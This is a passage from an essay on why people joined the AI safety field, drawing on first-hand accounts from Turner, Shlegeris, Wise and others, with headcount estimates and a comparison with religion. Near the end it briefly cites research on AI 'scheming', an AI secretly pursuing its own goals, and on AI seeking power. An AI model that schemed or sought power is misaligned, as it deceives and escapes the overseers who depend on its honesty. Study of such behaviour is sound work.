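The figure of 1,100 is a little less precise than it looks. The estimator found organisations with web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed each one's staff numbers from its team page, LinkedIn and publications. An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that its real number was closer to 18 than the 10 listed, and that the method misses many Chinese groups and people who work on safety in ordinary university departments. Others thought the list counted too many staff at some of the broader policy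 institutes, because only part of those institutes' work concerns advanced AI. Overall, the estimate is probably too low for the whole field, so 1,100 is better read as the number of people at recognisable AI safety organisations.

By those figures, the fifteen organizations in the table employ about 250 people, less than a quarter of the total. The table leaves out the UK's AI Security Institute, with about 75 people, and the European AI Office, with about 50, though each is larger than most of the fifteen. Governments recruit through job advertisements and often want a policy background, so adding these two would probably lower the early channels' share.

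The model behind the estimate gives about 50 people in 2015, but it assumes that every organisation has always been its present size, and someone who was around then remembers at most 30 people doing this kind of research. By the end of that year MIRI alone had Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Taylor, Critch and Garrabrant. Those seven would have been almost a quarter of a field of 30, but would be well under 1% of today's field of 1,100. Arguments about how much the early channels mattered often depend on which year people have in mind.

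The field's staff are now changing much faster than its leaders. By one estimate, AI safety fellowships will turn out between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, about twice the size of the whole field in the 2025 count. Many won't find a job in the field. MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but it is among the most selective programmes, and others probably place a smaller share. MATS also says that 10% of its alumni have founded AI safety organisations, and Apollo Research grew out of the programme. If that continues, a table of leaders made in 2036 will include far more people who entered the field by applying to a programme.

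## What people say about why they joined

Far more people read HPMOR or LessWrong than worked on AI safety, so reading alone can't explain why some gave up a job or a degree to work on it. Five motives keep coming up in first-hand accounts. Some people already wanted to do great good before they heard about AI. Others enjoyed the technical problem, trusted particular people, were glad to find like-minded company, or were afraid. Most mention more than one. Alex Turner, who switched his doctoral research from computational chemistry to AI safety in 2018, mentions nearly all of them.

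### Wanting to do good

A strong wish to help others does not always lead people into AI safety. Soares wanted to save the world long before he heard about AI, but Julia Wise's wish to help others kept her away from the field for six years.

When Wise read LessWrong in 2011, she didn't want another cause competing with global health. She could see how a badly designed AI might be the end of everything, but she thought there was so much suffering in the world that this might not be so bad. She has since noticed that she worries more about lives not worth living when she is depressed. She also didn't understand what MIRI was doing with its donations, and the people who wrote about AI all seemed to be "California tech guys", which wasn't her culture.

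Another reader went through the Sequences in about 2012 and quickly agreed that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could be terrible, but was still upset that AI was so prominent in effective altruism. The reader thought this put people off the movement and so meant fewer children were saved from malaria.

Soares and Wise both wanted to do as much good as they could. Soares let nobody down when he dropped his plan for reforming government, because hardly anyone would listen to it. Wise, however, would have had to direct money away from people she had already decided to help. The wish to do good may explain why someone would rearrange their life for a cause, but it can just as easily keep them loyal to the one they already have.

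### An interesting problem

Kosoy found a mathematical theory of AI before she found the argument that AI was dangerous, and she has worked on the theory ever since. She is the clearest case of someone drawn in by the problem itself. Turner says in *Swimming Upstream*, his 2018 account of the switch, that it took an intense desire to "step up" to get him studying at all, and that he found the mathematics fun only after he had started.

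He was thinking of applying for a summer internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which wanted a research proposal, but he hadn't yet read any results in the field. So he opened the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, picked the problem that interested him most and thought of an approach in about twenty minutes. He described being the first to see something in a certain way as pure joy.

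Four years later, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, Turner (2022) was less sure that this joy had been good for his work. He recalled a conversation at Berkeley in 2019 in which Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, suggested that he draw up a complete picture of the alignment problem. The idea made him uncomfortable, and he told himself that he should read more papers first. He went back to proving theorems, because it felt good and he knew when he had finished. He now thought he should have stopped working much earlier on his two main subjects, how to limit an AI's side effects and why an AI might seek power. A fellow researcher replied that the work on power was worthwhile because a formal paper helped to convince machine learning researchers that alignment is hard.

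Interest in the problems seems to explain why people stay in AI safety better than why they join. People who are good at mathematics can find interesting problems elsewhere, often for better pay. Nanda, who had an offer from a trading firm, came to love AI safety work only after he had decided that he should spend his career on the risk.

### Trusting particular people

Buck Shlegeris had known the argument that AI is dangerous since he was a child reading LessWrong. When he considered working for MIRI, he only needed to find out whether its research would help, and by his own account he never really found out.

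Shlegeris was the first engineer at a startup called Triplebyte and was earning to give. By 2017 he respected Open Philanthropy so much that earning to give seemed to have little point, but two prominent effective altruists advised him to keep his job, so he stayed for a few more months. He later called staying an obvious mistake and couldn't explain their advice. Meanwhile MIRI had offered him an internship, but he would have had to quit his job to take it. When he finally quit, he studied machine learning and conducted technical interviews for MIRI as a volunteer. Then he got two offers at once, a full-time job at MIRI and a month's trial with Paul Christiano at OpenAI, and took the trial. Afterwards OpenAI told him to learn more machine learning and reapply if he wanted to, and he accepted the job at MIRI.

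In November 2019, a reader asked Shlegeris, then a researcher at MIRI, why he had joined. He answered that he had done so "without a strong inside view model of why their work made sense", meaning that he couldn't have justified MIRI's approach from his own understanding. He had read a lot about it online but thought he had judged it pretty badly. He had relied mostly on his regard for Soares, whose thoughts on computer science and physics had deeply impressed him, and Yudkowsky, who seemed very smart from his writing. He also believed he would be more useful to MIRI than to other organisations, because he knew functional programming (a style of writing software) and could help with recruiting.

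This was a defensible way to choose, since nobody can check every step of a research programme before joining it, and a newcomer may be better at judging people than theorems. But clever people's research plans often fail. One researcher, replying to Turner's 2022 post, recalled Soares saying that learning a lot of physics hadn't helped his research much. If so, Soares's thoughts on physics gave Shlegeris little evidence about MIRI's chances of success.

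Trust can also pass from one person to the next. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had wanted to be more like Yudkowsky, Shlegeris and Christiano, and had felt "in the red" until he knew as much as they did. He studied topology and analysis partly to catch up. When a passage by a high-status person confused him, he assumed that he was misreading it. Shlegeris had himself relied on Soares and Yudkowsky. If five people agree because they all trust the same two, their agreement is closer to two independent opinions than to five.

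Wise came to take the danger from AI seriously because she trusted a friend and colleague, a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit who had once worked at an early version of MIRI. The friend also belonged to Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. In 2017 the friend talked to some of her old friends at MIRI and became very worried that advanced AI might arrive soon. Wise felt that she was one of "My People", and began to care about AI herself. Wise then took a fresh look at what anyone could do about it, and by that time there was work on AI policy that she found easier to understand.

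Wise concluded that people should pay attention to ideas from outside their own group. A reader pointed out that she had done the opposite, since she changed her mind only when someone in her own group was worried. Wise agreed and said she would have liked a less arbitrary way to decide where to direct her attention.

Trust and a good argument do not always persuade people to join. Tom Chivers, a British journalist, reviewed *Superintelligence* for the Telegraph in about 2014, heard from some rationalists who liked the review, and read the Sequences. He later wrote a book about the community, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). Many rationalists were wary of him, but Paul Crowley took him under his wing. Chivers came to respect Crowley and Anna Salamon so much that when he disagrees with either of them, he first thinks he is probably wrong. He considered the case for working on existential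 risk legitimate, but he gave his money to GiveWell, whose charities fight malaria and parasitic worms, because he thought it would make more difference there than at a large research institute.

Chivers also wondered whether the argument was a case of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a mugger promises to repay you many times over if you hand him your wallet. You don't believe him, but he can keep raising the sum until even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make it a good bet. A reader objected that the term applies to chances of less than about one in a trillion, which is far below the risk people in AI safety usually have in mind. As a journalist, Chivers could also do something about AI without changing his profession, by writing a book.

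### Finding company

Krakovna joined the community for the company and came to AI safety afterwards. Turner also wanted company, and in early comments on LessWrong, before he worked on alignment, he wrote that he would love to have friends from the site. He proposed small groups that would meet for half an hour a week to report what they had studied and set goals for the next week. He thought newcomers would feel better about their own chances if they saw people who weren't already "supergeniuses like Eliezer" getting something done. Another user replied that the field desperately needed people who could start on their own. Turner agreed, but thought that many people were close to that point and would keep going with some support.

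Shlegeris felt extremely alienated from society when he was young, and thinks this made him question common beliefs, with both good and bad results. He credits much of the improvement in his judgement to the people he later spent time with, including effective altruists at Stanford, his colleagues at Triplebyte and the rationalists.

The same community put other people off. Wise felt that she didn't belong among the people on LessWrong. The reader who resented the attention to AI had been willing to believe in the danger but was wary of becoming a "capital-B Believer". This reader thought that when there was hardly any work to do, people could show they took AI seriously only by some grand gesture, such as moving to Berkeley. In 2019 someone told Shlegeris that his talk of finding the smartest people was exciting but made them feel sad and left out, because they probably weren't one of those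 people.

### Fear

Turner had read several popular explanations of AI risk and various LessWrong posts before *Superintelligence*, but none had made him feel that he personally had to act. He thought the book affected him because it made him think seriously about the problem for a long time. He doubted that other people could just pick it up and react the same way, and said that a year earlier he would have got stuck on the words he didn't know. He became serious about AI safety only when his worry overcame his doubt that he could do anything.

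Wise and Turner both knew the argument long before it frightened them. Fear isn't much use to someone who can't see anything to do, and Taylor's account of her last months at MIRI shows how much harm it can do. Fear can also fade. After about four years in the field, Turner realised for a second time that everyone could actually die. He wrote in 2022 that until then he had spent a lot of his energy worrying about upvotes and whether anyone could find a mistake in his posts.

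In an early comment, Turner said that, apart from human extinction, he was most afraid of achieving nothing compared to his potential. A small field working on an enormous problem is very attractive to a talented student with this fear. *Swimming Upstream* is more about duty and love of the work.

### How Turner checked his decision

Turner was the student Salamon asked why he was working on molecules. He felt at the time that he was avoiding the question. About a week later he used goal factoring and a solo version of double crux, techniques he had learned at CFAR, and admitted that if he changed nothing, he would spend the next four years on work he didn't want to do. Soon afterwards the Center for Human-Compatible AI accepted him for the internship.

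He was in the second year of his doctorate and had a paid research position. If he left the position, he would have no promise of funding after the summer and might have to drop out or go heavily into debt. His adviser didn't agree that preparing for more advanced AI was important.

Turner checked both his idea and his plan to switch. He was afraid of becoming attached to an idea he had come up with in twenty minutes, so he tried to prove that it was useless, then wrote code and ran experiments. The results supported it. He asked for advice from CFAR staff, his university's confidential advisers, and a mailing list of CFAR alumni that included researchers at MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. He also did a pre-mortem, in which he imagined that a year had passed and the switch had clearly been a terrible mistake, then asked why. He dealt with the few reasons he came up with.

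He also looked for people who disagreed with him. When he noticed that the computer scientist Dan Weld had said something he didn't accept, he went straight to Weld's interview. He reminded himself that most graduate students who disagree with an adviser like this are probably wrong and later regret it. He eventually decided he understood the case for AI safety well enough to trust it over an expert's opinion. His adviser argued against the move and against alignment research in general, but respected the decision.

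Most of these checks were about whether he could make the switch safely, and he tested much less thoroughly whether AI safety deserved it. Apart from the university's advisers, the people he consulted came from a community that already took the danger seriously. He says he read Weld's interview but not what he learned from it, and he doesn't describe his adviser's objections. A mathematician making a similar move replied that his own had been easier because his advisers knew nothing about AI and had no real opinion. That also gave him one fewer chance to find out if he was wrong.

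Turner has never publicly said he regretted the switch. He found a new adviser at Oregon State University, and by the time Filan (2021) interviewed him about his research, he had written papers on how to make AI systems cautious and why they might seek power. After his doctorate he became a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley and later joined Google DeepMind. In 2022 he wrote that staying in computational chemistry would have been awful for him. His regrets were about what he chose to work on within AI safety, which his pre-mortem had not covered.

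### Motive and channel

| Person | Early channel | Motive the person stressed | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares | Essays | Wish to save the world | At MIRI since 2014 |
| Muehlhauser | LessWrong | The argument itself | Left MIRI in 2015 for GiveWell; later a grant-maker |
| Kosoy | LessWrong | The mathematical problem | Still working on the theory |
| Taylor | The Sequences | Importance of the work; company | Left MIRI in 2017; still writes on the subject |
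| Krakovna | Minicamp and meetups | Company | At DeepMind since 2017 |
| Shlegeris | LessWrong | Trust in Soares and Yudkowsky | Left MIRI; runs Redwood Research |
| Turner | HPMOR, then a CFAR workshop | Fear, the problem, company | Left DeepMind in 2026 |
| Wise | LessWrong | Trust in a colleague | Donates, and encourages others to consider such work |

People who came through reading mostly emphasize ideas, while Krakovna, who came through events, emphasizes people. This difference is partly inevitable, because it is easier to make friends at events than by reading. Shlegeris's account doesn't fit this pattern, since his regard for Yudkowsky came from Yudkowsky's writing.

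Those who relied on trust don't seem to have left sooner. Soares, who was convinced by argument, has spent twelve years at MIRI. Shlegeris and Muehlhauser both left MIRI, but all three still work on the problem or fund people who do. Eight people are far too few to settle the matter, and all of them stayed long enough for others to notice them.

What people took on trust may matter more. Shlegeris took MIRI's research plan on trust, but he had accepted the danger years earlier, so he could leave MIRI without losing his reason to work on AI safety. Wise relied on a friend's judgment that the danger deserved her attention. If she had later decided her friend was wrong, she might have had less reason to continue.

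Turner lost confidence in Google DeepMind, but not in his reason for joining it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he wrote that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign a deal to let the Pentagon use its AI. He disagreed with them and wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and oversight. Google signed a deal without restrictions that he thought would prevent autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. According to Free Press Journal's *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, the contract includes a statement that the system is not intended for these uses, but gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Turner resigned in June, had no new job in July, and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He was doing independent AI safety work while he decided what to do next, as JawaPos reported in *AI Google untuk Pentagon Picu Gejolak Internal* (2026).

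### The comparison with religion

Many academics found this kind of recruitment off-putting. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, said that until quite recently most academics viewed the field with the wariness people feel towards a stranger who wants to convert them to a religion. She added that safety research has since become very popular among students. She was describing how it feels to be recruited, which is a separate matter from whether AI is dangerous.

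The community's resemblance to a cult is still easy to see. People who worry about AI warn of a catastrophe that could end the world, and many of them credit Yudkowsky's writings with changing their lives. They give money to the cause and often live together. While deciding whether to change careers, Turner reminded himself of the "Litany of Tarski", a short formula from the Sequences about wanting to believe only what is true. When he listed his mistakes in 2022, one reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, congratulated him on progress "in the Way" and on acquiring more "dignity". Another reader knew that "dignity" was shorthand for improving humanity's chances of survival, but still said the remark gave off a strong "cult vibe".

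Soares's months of reconsideration, Tallinn's search for a faulty step in the argument, and Turner's pre-mortem show that they took the decision seriously. But religious converts also study for years and struggle with doubts, so a slow and self-critical conversion doesn't distinguish joining AI safety from joining a religion. It matters more whether members of the community could notice if they were wrong, and say so.

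Turner's 2022 post contains evidence on both sides. Another researcher, Quintin Pope, had brought him a new approach to alignment, and after a few days Turner's instinct was that it was broadly right. He then noticed that he was refusing to think so, because believing that the problem might be solvable seemed "Insufficiently Skeptical". He had felt that pessimism was the respectable opinion and had been conforming to it. He decided that a 5% chance of a short path to a solution was worth the 95% chance of looking silly, and he promoted the idea. He later described this on LessWrong, where the editors chose the post for the site's podcast. A sect would be unlikely to publicize a member's complaint that he had been too deferential. Even so, Turner was disagreeing about how to solve the problem, and he never questioned whether there was one.

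Researchers who are afraid of AI may read too much into behaviour that looks rogue, according to a paper on "scheming" (an AI secretly pursuing its own goals) quoted in Transformer. The paper said most studies of scheming came from a small, close-knit group who already expected very powerful AI soon. Researchers who joined because they were afraid should take this seriously, since they have a personal reason to find what they expected. Outsiders have biases too. The engineers who build AI have a financial reason not to find such behaviour, and most of Krueger's colleagues in Montreal hadn't thought about the question.

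### Telling the story afterwards

LessWrong readers admire good reasoning, so anyone who explains there why they joined has a reason to emphasize arguments and leave out loneliness or ambition. Some accounts were also meant to influence readers. Turner addressed *Swimming Upstream* to aspiring AI safety researchers and asked whether they too were among the people who should do something. Muehlhauser told his story in a book meant to persuade. Either writer could have made his story more inspiring without inventing anything, just by omitting the dull or embarrassing parts.

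Accounts that make the teller look worse are usually easier to believe. Shlegeris was spending about half his time on recruitment and outreach for MIRI when he admitted that he had joined without really understanding its approach. A more flattering story would have helped him more as a recruiter. Wise described her change of mind as far from ideal. But effective altruists and rationalists think well of people who admit their mistakes, so these admissions can also make the teller look good.

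Turner took unusual care to avoid hindsight. He noted in his 2018 account that he had thought of each essay from the Sequences at the time, and had not fitted the account to them afterwards. He also left in a claim he no longer believed, because removing it would have misrepresented his thinking. But in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, he wrote that in 2018 he had been living inside a story about an "upstart alignment researcher", and felt dejected when he hurt his hands, couldn't type and no longer fitted the part. So even an account written at the time can mislead, because people may already be seeing their lives as a story.

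In 2022 he also remembered that he would rather have been expelled than miss the internship, and that this gave him the courage to look for a new adviser. In the 2018 account, he weighs debt, funding and his adviser's objections before deciding. Both accounts may be true, but if he was already willing to be expelled, some of his checks were probably preparation for a decision he had more or less made.

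Hardly anyone writes about why they didn't join or didn't stay. Turner published a long essay about leaving DeepMind because he left in protest and wanted other people to know why. Someone who reads the Sequences, worries about AI and then takes an unrelated job has no such reason to write. In one of the early discussions that Turner joined, the complaint was that people kept turning up in AI safety wanting to help, found that it wasn't easy, and went back to their lives. Turner thought that warning them about the difficulty beforehand would nearly solve the problem, but nobody seems to have asked the people who left why they had gone.
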